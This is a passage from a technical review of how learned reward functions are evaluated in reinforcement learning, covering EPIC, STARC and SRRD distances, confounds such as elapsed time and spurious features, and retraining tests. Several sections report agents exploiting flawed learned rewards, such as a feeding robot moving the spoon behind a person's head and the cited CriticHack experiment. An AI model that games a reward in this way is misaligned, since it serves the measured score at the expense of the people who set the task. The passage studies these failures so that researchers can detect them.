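c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s).

S' is now drawn from the states that can follow action a in state s, and V is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. The result is how much higher the expected return is when taking action a once and then following the policy than when following the policy from the start. In the S, L, R, T example, it is 1 for turning left, −1 for turning right and 0 for the other steps under both rewards, as with DARD.

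Averaging over S' removes differences caused by redistribution. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 4 and a risky one worth 5 on average, VAL turns both reward functions into −0.5 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky one, if the fixed policy chooses each action with equal probability.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. This follows from Skalse and Abate's theorem, because c and n together remove differences due to shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, and removing any other difference would give a distance of 0 to some rewards that rank policies differently.

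For distances above 0, Skalse and colleagues define regret more broadly than the start of this report does. Their definition covers any two policies, π₁ and π₂, where the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Regret is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns.

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that this loss is never more than U × d, so a small distance rules out a large loss. It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies has a loss of at least L × d, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. But the constants can depend on the environment, so a distance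 of 0.1 can imply different limits on the loss in different environments.

EPIC is not sound in this sense, even though it has a regret bound. Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right, and either choice leads to W or Z with equal probability. The true and learned rewards both give 100 for W and −100 for Z, but the true reward adds 1 for going left and the learned reward adds 1 for going right. The 100 and −100 cancel on average, so the expected true return is 1 for left and 0 for right. An agent trained on the learned reward goes right and gets the lower expected true return.

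Across the four combinations of action and outcome, the true rewards are 101, −99, 100 and −100, and the learned rewards are 100, −100, 101 and −99. If no later step earns anything, canonicalising adds the same constant to all of these, and the EPIC distance is 0.005. With rewards near ±1,000 instead of ±100, the distance falls to 0.0005, but the agent still gets the lowest return available. The regret bound still holds because ‖R‖₂ grows as fast as D shrinks. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be judged against the range of returns the agent could get, and by that standard EPIC guarantees nothing here. VAL averages over outcomes first and gives the largest possible distance.

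EPIC isn't complete either, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that order all policies identically. Any distance that ignores the environment has this problem because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, even very different rewards cause no regret in an environment where actions make no difference. STARC avoids the problem by tying each distance to one environment. Nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues found that its canonical form isn't always a shaped version of the original reward, so the canonical form may order policies differently.

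They then tested how well these distances track regret. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, drew 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and calculated the regret between the best policies for each pair. With the same norms for scaling and distance, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL.

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873, while one unsuitable pair of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052. However, the experiment used randomly generated rewards in environments with random outcomes, where redistribution matters a good deal. VAL's advantage from removing redistribution would be smaller in a deterministic environment, and the experiment doesn't show how the errors of a trained reward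 network would affect the distances.

### Comparing rewards from sparse data

All three distances work best when researchers can evaluate both rewards on any step. Sometimes they have only a recorded set of steps with rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) showed that canonicalisation can then go wrong even if every recorded reward is correct.

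The usual sample-based version of EPIC estimates the average reward for leaving a state by adding up the rewards in the data and dividing by the number of steps that complete data would contain. If complete data would contain eight steps and only two are present, each with a reward of 4, the estimate is 1 instead of 4. In simulations with eight states and random shaping, the canonical reward for a given step should have been the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with about three quarters missing.

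Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), has eight terms:

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s' and s in the data, leaving out final states in S₂. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded steps, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂. The terms up to γR(S₃, A, S₄) do the same job as EPIC's, but with next states that the data contain. Because S₁ to S₄ can be different sets, some of the potential is left over:

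γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄).

The remaining four terms cancel this. They introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The data may still lack the steps from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, although it will usually include some of them.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also derived limits on the error that missing steps can cause, relative to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. Most of SRRD's apparent threefold advantage over EPIC comes from how they define relative error. They bound the leftover shaping by 2M in the worst case for all three methods, then divide by a maximum size that grows with the number of terms in the formula. With γ = 0.9, their derivation limits the leftover shaping itself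 to 1.9M for EPIC, 1.71M for DARD and 1.54M for SRRD, a much smaller difference. SRRD's regret bound is also twice as loose as EPIC's, with 32K in place of 16K.

The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. On a 20×20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always 0, and used between one and 2,000 episodes of data. SRRD's distance approached 0 with less data than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of all combinations of states and actions, however many episodes there were, and EPIC did hardly better than a comparison without canonicalisation. When data were sparse, dividing by the number of steps found in the data, an easy correction, generally made the estimates more accurate, but SRRD still did best.

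This advantage depends on the two rewards differing mainly by shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise as large as the biggest reward, SRRD's lead narrowed. With noise five times as large, all the methods did about as badly as the raw comparison. Trained reward models have errors other than shaping, so these methods may improve only slightly on the raw comparison for them.

A second experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward. The data came from seven sources, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. For each source, Nyanhongo and colleagues computed rewards in four ways, three of them IRL methods, and assigned each reward to the agent whose known rewards were nearest. Averaged over the 28 combinations of source and method, accuracy was 67.3% for the raw Pearson distance, 69.9% for EPIC, 70.0% for DARD and 73.6% for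 SRRD. Canonicalisation helped by only a few percentage points. The task is easier than judging correctness, because two rewards from one agent can resemble each other and both be wrong.

Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't compare SRRD with STARC in these tests because VAL requires the value of a policy in every state. They argue that computing these values can take about as much computation as the training that a direct comparison is supposed to avoid. This claim seems too strong for large tasks, because the policy can be any fixed one, including random actions, and doesn't have to be good. But estimating its values still takes a neural network and a training run, which EPIC doesn't need.

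### Coverage, noise and the missing true reward

It is unclear how widely researchers use these distances. A 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues lists EPIC, DARD and STARC together as one of three standard ways to evaluate a learned reward, along with testing the trained policy and inspecting the reward in a readable form. But in 2026, both Chen and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues used plain correlations in the comparisons described earlier. One reason may be that a plain correlation takes a line of code, while the corrected distances require choosing a sampling distribution, transition model or norm, and these choices can change the result.

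None of the corrections makes up for missing coverage, as Mirage's low EPIC distances on random and expert data showed. The STARC guarantees apply to every policy in an environment, but only when the distance is computed exactly. In a large task, researchers have to estimate it from a sample, which may miss the places where the learned reward is wrong.

Estimation also adds noise, and a test by Skalse and colleagues in the Reacher environment shows how much. They used VAL to compare the true reward with four others. On their scale, equivalent rewards are 0 apart, unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart, and opposite rewards are 2 apart.

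| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The distances put the rewards in the right order, but the shaped reward should have been at 0. Its distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.60 between the canonical rewards, and a researcher who didn't know that the two rewards were equivalent would probably have rejected the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the method counts all noise as positive distance. That explains the overestimate for the shaped reward, but not why the reversed reward came out at 1.71 instead of 2. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both, because it pulls their correlation towards zero and the distance towards 1.41. Researchers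 can estimate how large a distance noise alone can produce by including an equivalent reward in each comparison, as this test did.

Finally, all of these methods need a second reward to compare with. If the true reward is known but hard to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a limited number of its values. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward, by the triangle inequality. Checking that the stand-in is this close still requires access to the true reward. Without that access, they suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting those in larger clusters more, although related methods can share a mistake.

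## Whether a consistent trend shows that the task was learned

Researchers usually run the agreement test because they want to know whether a method has learned the task. Getting from matching scores to that conclusion takes several steps:

1. On the sampled actions, the learned and true scores rise and fall together.
2. Neither chance nor some third factor behind both scores explains the match.
3. The learned reward therefore contains information about the task.
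4. An agent trained on it would therefore learn to do the task.

The test measures only how well the scores match, and any further claim needs separate support. "Learned the task" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the learned reward contains some information that correlates with the task on the sampled data. A stronger claim is that it encodes the goal, so it would still rate outcomes correctly if the things that usually accompany success changed. The strongest is that it is safe to optimise, so an agent that searches for high learned scores will find high true ones. Mirage, for instance, matched the true reward almost everywhere in PointMaze but was not safe to optimise.

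Chance is easier to rule out than other explanations, such as third factors, though a large number of scored steps can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If n pairs of scores are independent of each other and the two scores in each pair are unrelated, their correlation is typically within about 1/√n of zero, or 0.01 for 10,000 pairs. But neighbouring steps in an episode resemble each other, so 10,000 steps from ten episodes may contain little more independent evidence than ten pairs. Correlations of 0.3 are common by chance with only ten pairs.

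### Scores that rise with time

Elapsed time is a common third factor when a reward model rates a robot's progress from camera images. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, choose which of two images showed a task closer to completion. They fitted a reward to its choices, then plotted that reward against true progress along an expert's run in three simulated tasks. The curves for opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal were noisy but peaked when the task was furthest along. The curve for sweeping a cube into a hole peaked at the wrong point. Although sweeping had the worst plot, the policy trained with their method on that task still outperformed one trained on preferences taken from the benchmark's own reward.

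A smooth rising curve would also be weak evidence, because almost anything that rises steadily will correlate with progress on a successful run. Suppose a robot carries a cup to a shelf, and its true progress over five frames is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A reward that returns the frame number has a correlation of 1 with true progress. In another run, the robot gets halfway and then goes back, so its progress is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The correlation for that run is 0. Pooling the two runs gives a correlation of 0.55, and adding more successful runs would raise it.

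Researchers often check progress models with value-order correlation, which is Spearman's correlation between the predicted value and the frame number on successful runs. Frame order takes the place of the true reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that any score that rises with time will do well on this measure. A model can also do worse on it for correctly lowering its predicted value when the robot makes a mistake. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore uses the measure only for clean successes and evaluates retries and failures separately.

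*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of leaving out mistakes. Its dataset has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles. Every mistake is marked frame by frame, and the progress targets fall during mistakes. Only one of the 196 recordings in the parcel test set contained a mistake, and all seven models had rank correlations of at least 0.986 with the targets. In the bottle test set, 25 of 120 recordings contained mistakes. Two ways of reading a single progress value from the same model's predictions both scored 0.999 on parcels, but 0.959 and 0.870 on bottles. Every recording in the dataset ended in success, so even the bottle results don't show how the models perform when the robot never recovers.

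*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) included such runs across 35 tasks, with robots that made an error and then corrected it, tried and failed to correct it, or carried on regardless. Some models that scored well on forward progress responded poorly when the task moved backwards, and a predicted value could even rise while a video played in reverse. Reversing a video separates progress from time, because the task is undone as time passes.

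Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models' final scores ranked runs well enough to select good ones. However, their scores during a run tracked how much of the run had passed more closely than they tracked the state of the task. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to filter recordings, but an agent trained on the scores of individual steps could earn reward for continuing to act without making progress on the task.

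Failed runs can also provide good evidence for a reward. In a reed-cutting task from *Motus2* (2026), the predicted value in a failed run rose to 0.27, tracking the value in the successful run. When the first cut lifted the reed without severing it, the value dropped to −0.39 within two seconds. The model had no information about how the run would end, and a value based only on elapsed time could not have dropped that way. However, this is only one of a handful of illustrative runs. *TimeRewarder* (2025) also compared successful and failed runs, and found that an earlier method, VIP, did not clearly separate them.

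### Resemblance to the expert

A reward learned from demonstrations may score how closely an action resembles the expert's instead of whether it serves the expert's purpose. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* that an agent trained alongside such a reward can still behave exactly as intended.

They used Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The algorithm knew the task reward, which covered what the arm should achieve, but had to learn a "common-sense" reward, which covered how the arm should behave in any task. They designed two simple common-sense rewards, one highest when the end of the arm moved at a target speed of 0.8 and the other highest when the action norm, the total size of the motor commands, was 3. Both rewards were the same for every task, so they should have been easy to transfer.

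In the first experiment, adversarial IRL learned from 60,000 expert trajectories on a single task, in which the arm reaches a point near a wall. The agent trained during IRL acquired the desired speed or action norm. Glazer and colleagues then trained a new agent from scratch on the finished reward plus the task reward. This agent completed the task every time but didn't acquire the desired behaviour, even though the task and target were the same. Two other tasks gave similar results. For the speed reward, the correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

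The low correlation was a correct warning here, but on its own it wouldn't have proved that the reward was bad. With ideal training in a deterministic environment, the learned part would be

f(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s),

where r is the true common-sense reward and V(s) is the expert's value for a state in that task. This follows because the task reward plus f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The extra terms are shaping, so f could correlate weakly with r and still train a new agent well. The new agent's failure shows that the learned reward had a worse fault, presumably errors on actions unlike the expert's, as in PointMaze.

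Glazer and colleagues then varied the demonstrations, first using experts with five different targets in one task, and later experts from six tasks with five targets each. The table shows the new agents' speed and action norm as shares of the desired values. The ranges cover five tasks.

| Source of the common-sense reward | New agent's task | Speed | Action norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, five targets | Same task, new targets | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
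| One task, five targets | Different task | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
| Six tasks | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| None (task reward only) | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Agents trained on a reward learned from a single task did about as well in other tasks as an agent with no common-sense reward. The reward learned from six tasks transferred to the unseen task, which agents trained on it completed at least 98.9% of the time. On that task, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action norm.

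Glazer and colleagues explain that sharing one reward across tasks makes it less likely to capture task-specific behaviour and spurious correlations. This may be because, in the formula above, r stays the same across tasks but V differs, so a single function f can't easily include the right V for all of them.

A correlation of 0.88 is much better evidence on an unseen task than on a training task, because familiarity with the training experts' habits helps less on a new task. Still, the experiment produced only three correlations, for two very simple rewards, and the algorithm was given the task reward in advance. When a multi-task version of adversarial IRL had to learn each task's whole reward, its speed was only 0.11 and it completed the task 67.5% of the time, even with demonstrations of the test task.

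Another remedy is to change what the discriminator compares, so that its scores stay informative once the agent imitates the expert well. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) trained the discriminator to separate successful runs from failed ones, a difference that remains however good the agent becomes. They tested the learned rewards on unseen tasks from three families with more than 1,000 variants in total. The rewards improved training on these tasks, and on some they did about as well as hand-engineered rewards. The method needs a success signal, which simulators can usually provide.

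### Knowing the best action without knowing the goal

A learned reward can also match the true reward because it encodes which action is best in each state. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the return from acting optimally throughout:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and all other actions have negative advantages. The table shows the advantages for the rabbit's six moves, with γ = 0.9.

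| Move | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| A to C (hazard) | −100 | −100 |
| B to A | 0 | −1.9 |
| B to D (carrot) | 10 | 0 |
| C to A | 0 | −1.9 |
| C to D (carrot) | 10 | 0 |

The columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83, yet the advantage includes no bonus for reaching the carrot. That move scores the same as moving from A to B. A rabbit trained on the advantage will still find the carrot, because the best actions lead there.

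This can fail when actions have new effects, as with the diversion in the S, L, R, T example. If the controls in square A are swapped, a learned reward that depends only on the state and action still favours "east", which now leads to the hazard.

Fu and colleagues showed this effect in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 in all other states. Adversarial IRL recovered a shaped advantage when the learned reward could depend on both state and action, but recovered the true reward up to a constant when it could depend only on state. They then drew new transition probabilities. The policy optimised for the state-only reward was still optimal, while the one optimised for the state-and-action reward did only slightly better than random.

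Larger tasks gave similar results. In a maze with a wall that moved after training, state-and-action rewards led the agent down the old route, which was now blocked. Fu and colleagues also disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl forwards, with a return of 130, against 316 with the true reward. With the alternatives, it didn't move forwards at all.

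Restricting the reward to states isn't a general solution. It couldn't have worked for the action-norm reward of Glazer and colleagues, which depends entirely on the action. And it wasn't enough in PointMaze, even before the wall moved.

Rewards learned from preferences can also be advantages. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people are more likely to judge clips by how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, two clips both have a total reward of −2, but the moves in one are optimal while those in the other lose 4 units of return. People would probably prefer the clip with the optimal moves. If they do choose this way, the standard method learns an approximation of the advantage, which its users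 mistake for the reward.

Knox and colleagues proved that using an exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies in the original environment, whatever discount is used in training. It also makes learning faster, because the immediate reward already identifies the best action. An exact advantage can therefore be safe to optimise in that environment even if it doesn't encode the goal.

The agreement test does little to identify an advantage. The advantage leads to the best behaviour in both examples, but the correlation was 0.99 for the rabbit and is exactly 0 for the four steps of the S, L, R, T example.

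Learned advantages are approximate, and the errors can matter a great deal. Because the preferences do not fix the zero point, an agent may be able to earn a positive total by going round a loop, in which case it will never finish the task. If every loop loses reward, it will finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid environments. They compared training on the learned function as a reward with choosing the action it scored highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop with the highest total reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode to the preference data moved the zero point closer to where it should be, but not all the way.

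### Features that accompany success

In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can confuse running right with getting the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same kind of mistake in a learned reward "reward confusion."

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They trained each reward on 52,326 pairs of trajectories, labeling the one with the higher true reward as better. They then tested the learned reward on 1,770 new pairs and used it to train a policy. In the table, "own policy" is the policy trained on the learned reward, and "expert" is the one trained on the true reward.

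| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return: own policy | Learned return: expert | Success: own policy | Success: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the training algorithm found a policy that scored higher than the expert under the learned reward, so the poor results were not caused by a failure to optimise that reward. If the expert had scored higher, the learned reward could have been good and the algorithm could have failed to optimise it.

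The feeding task shows how a reward can be so accurate and still fail. The learned reward encouraged a low signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of a small distance. In a simplified version, the true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d, where d is the signed difference, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The correlation between the two rewards is 1 in front of the mouth and −1 behind it. Nearly all the training data came from in front of the face, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

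In the reaching task, high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. The trained robot folded its arm and spun it far faster than the speeds in the data. The weak correlation was enough to ruin the policy because the agent could increase the speed so much.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model misused the spoon's position, an input it needed. Hiding relevant information did even more damage. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was essential only for learning the reward.

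Tien and colleagues also added errors to the preferences and measured EPIC distances between the learned rewards and the true reward. The rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean preferences on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the data from policy training. An agreement test on the reward-learning data would therefore have ranked the worse rewards higher.

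A more direct check is to break the link between the feature and success. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one because of its size. A reward that depends only on colour orders every training pair correctly, but gets every pair wrong if the colours are swapped. A reward that depends on size still gets them all right. Hwang and colleagues ran this kind of test with simulated robots, using a method that adds short reasons to the preferences, such as "because it picks up the large box". The method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives after such changes, and its policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

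*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states the general requirement that a reward should not change when only irrelevant attributes change.

### Controls that strengthen the inference

Each rival explanation predicts a particular result when the researcher changes the comparison.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
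| Elapsed time | Use the frame number as a reward | It correlates with the true reward about as well |
| Structure of the inputs | Score the steps with untrained networks | Some of them correlate about as well |
| Steady activity | Add failed and reversed runs | The learned score keeps rising as the true score falls |
| The expert's habits | Score an unseen task | The correlation drops |
| Best action in this environment | Change the effects of actions and retrain | The new agent repeats the old actions |
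| Accompanying feature | Separate the feature from success | The learned score follows the feature |

The frame-number control takes almost no work, and its result can be used to adjust the original correlation. If r is the correlation between learned and true scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with time, the partial correlation

(r − r₁r₂) / √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

measures what remains after removing a linear trend in time from both. Suppose r is 0.90 and both scores have a correlation of 0.95 with time. The partial correlation is then −0.03, so the shared trend accounts for the whole match. A similar check that doesn't assume a straight line is to pair the learned scores from one run with the true scores from another at the same frame numbers. If the correlation hardly changes, it contains little information about what happened in either run.

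Untrained networks are useful for comparison because a network's output depends on its inputs even before training. If one input is the distance to the goal, a random network may correlate with the true reward by accident, positively or negatively, so the researcher needs to test many random networks. If their correlations range from −0.4 to 0.4, a learned reward's correlation of 0.18 is within the range found without training, while 0.88 is well above it. Glazer and colleagues report no such range, so we can't tell whether their single-task reward had learned anything about speed.

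Failed runs need to include different kinds of failure. *Robometer* (2026) distinguishes irreversible errors such as dropping an object, runs that stall or go back and forth, and runs in which the robot acts plausibly but violates the instruction. A reward that only detects movement would give a low score to a stalled run, but not to one in which the robot smoothly picks up the wrong object. Some methods, such as *Event2Reward* (2026), now train on failed runs, so testing them requires failures absent from the training data. Wrong-object failures are especially easy to overlook. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward increased both its success rate and how often it failed by handling the wrong object.

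## Training a new policy on the learned reward

The control that changes the effects of actions requires training a new agent on the learned reward. Many researchers skip the comparison of scores and judge a reward only by how well such an agent does. Gleave and colleagues call this test the "rollout method" and trace it to the earliest work on IRL.

### The procedure and the inverse learning error

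*BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses a typical procedure. The experimenters fix the learned reward and train a policy on it with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At regular intervals, they run the policy in the simulator for 100 episodes and average its true return. They also count the steps the policy needs to reach 90% of the expert's performance.

The policy has to be new because companion policies, which are trained alongside the reward, can do well even when a new agent trained on the finished reward does badly. This happened in PointMaze and in Glazer and colleagues' single-task experiment. McKinney and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly reported on companion policies.

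Arora and Doshi recommend summarising the result as the inverse learning error:

ILE = ‖V_E − V_L‖ₚ.

V_E(s) is the expected true return from state s under the expert's policy, and V_L(s) is the expected true return from s under the policy optimised for the learned reward. With p = 1, the norm adds up the absolute differences between the two across states, and with p = 2, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

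In the rabbit example, the learned reward has no penalty for the hazard, so a new policy may go north from A. The expert's values in A, B and C are 9, 10 and 10, and the new policy's are −91, 10 and 10. The error is 100 for any p. The two policies choose the same action in two of the three states, or 67%. This percentage would be the same if the hazard were harmless, but the error would be 0. Arora and Doshi therefore compare values instead of actions.

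Regret depends only on the states where episodes start, while the inverse learning error covers every state. A rabbit that always started in B would have zero regret but still an error of 100. Computing either measure requires the true reward.

### Good rewards that fail

Retraining tests the learned reward and the training algorithm together, so a researcher may wrongly reject a good reward if the algorithm fails to optimise it.

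In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions as Python code from expert demonstrations. They trained agents on these rewards in BabyAI, a set of small grid tasks, and trained other agents on the true reward with the same algorithm and settings. The table shows success rates for four of the tasks.

| Task | Trained on true reward | Trained on GRACE reward |
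|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Place an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 |

On the placing task, training on the true reward (middle column) did no better than training on the learned reward, so we can conclude almost nothing about the learned reward from this experiment. Without that column, the learned reward would look like a failure. The matching-door result is more informative, because the same algorithm could learn that task from the true reward.

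All of these rewards had already passed a test by scoring every expert state higher than every state from unsuccessful behaviour, but that wasn't always enough for training. In the two-door task, an early version of the reward identified success correctly, but agents trained on it got stuck because it gave them too little guidance along the way. Sapora and colleagues asked the language model to reshape the reward so that it rose steadily along expert trajectories, and the agents then solved the task. The lack of guidance is a fault if the reward is meant for training, but not if it is only meant to describe the task.

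A policy trained on a learned reward can earn more true reward than one trained on the true reward itself. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) learned a reward that is high for states and actions that experts visit often. They used it with two offline algorithms, which learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. Returns were scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On a task where a simulated hand hammers a nail, policies trained on the true reward scored 91 and 71, and those trained on the learned reward scored 112 and 117. Since the true reward also determined the scores, the algorithms must have failed to optimise it when trained on it directly.

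Copying the expert's actions without any reward scored 114 on the same task. An offline algorithm tends to stay close to its data, so when the data come from experts, the reward may contribute little to a high return. The learned reward made more of a difference on two harder tasks without recorded rewards. With one of the algorithms, it raised the score from 51 to 71 for stacking cubes and from 20 to 52 for turning a faucet. A retraining test on expert data therefore needs a baseline with no reward as well as one with the true reward.

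### Wrong rewards that pass

A policy trained on a learned reward shows only which behaviour that reward favours most in one environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, so the retraining test finds no regret. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B. Comparing the two rewards on all three states would have revealed the mistake immediately, because their Spearman correlation is 0.5 rather than 1.

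Gleave and colleagues also compared two rewards on a 3×3 grid, called Path and Cliff. When every move works as intended, both rewards have the same best policy, along the middle row. A researcher who trained a policy on each could conclude that the rewards were equivalent. But if the agent is likely enough to slip, the best policy for Cliff moves to the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 4. Considering only those two penalties, the detour is worthwhile when the chance of falling exceeds one in four.

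The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, so a direct comparison detects the difference. However, that distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 after canonicalisation, which many researchers would accept as good agreement.

Retraining in a second environment exposes some of these cases. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports regret in a target environment that has its own dynamics and discount:

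regret = J₂(π₂\*) − J₂(π̂₂).

J₂ is the true return in the new environment, π₂\* is the best policy there, and π̂₂ is the policy obtained from the learned reward. The experimenters also report the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards in the original environment. A small difference with a large regret would suggest that the learned reward's errors fall on steps that matter more in the new environment.

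A wrong reward can also pass this test because training stopped early. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards and then trained new policies on them from different random seeds. The policies were near-optimal in traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and glucose monitoring. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as in the repair. That may produce a good policy, but it means the reward is safe only if training stops at a particular point.

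Reporting only the best policy from a training run can hide a decline later in training. Azad and colleagues saved the policy with the highest true return in periodic tests of 25 episodes, then evaluated it on 50 new ones. The new episodes reduce the effect of a lucky test, but the result doesn't show whether further training made the policy worse. Using new random seeds also helps. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) selected rewards by their training results and found signs that some had overfitted to the seed used for selection.

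### One pair of estimates, two routes

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined both kinds of test for robots that learn a user's preferences. In their setting, a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features such as path length, and the robot has to learn the weights. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the user's. The most common, alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights:

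α = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

Alignment is closely related to the agreement test and equals the Pearson correlation between the learned and true scores if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally across the sampled trajectories. Reward-based measures use the user's weights to score a trajectory that the robot plans with the learned weights, as in the retraining test.

In one example, a robot drives at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride, so each has a weight of 0.5. Estimate A gives the short path a weight of 0.4 and the smooth ride 0.6, and estimate B does the reverse.

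| Estimate | Alignment | Regret, first destination | Regret, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

Alignment doesn't distinguish the two estimates, A and B, although B loses more than six times as much reward as A on the first route. A researcher who tested only that route would choose A, but B is better on the second.

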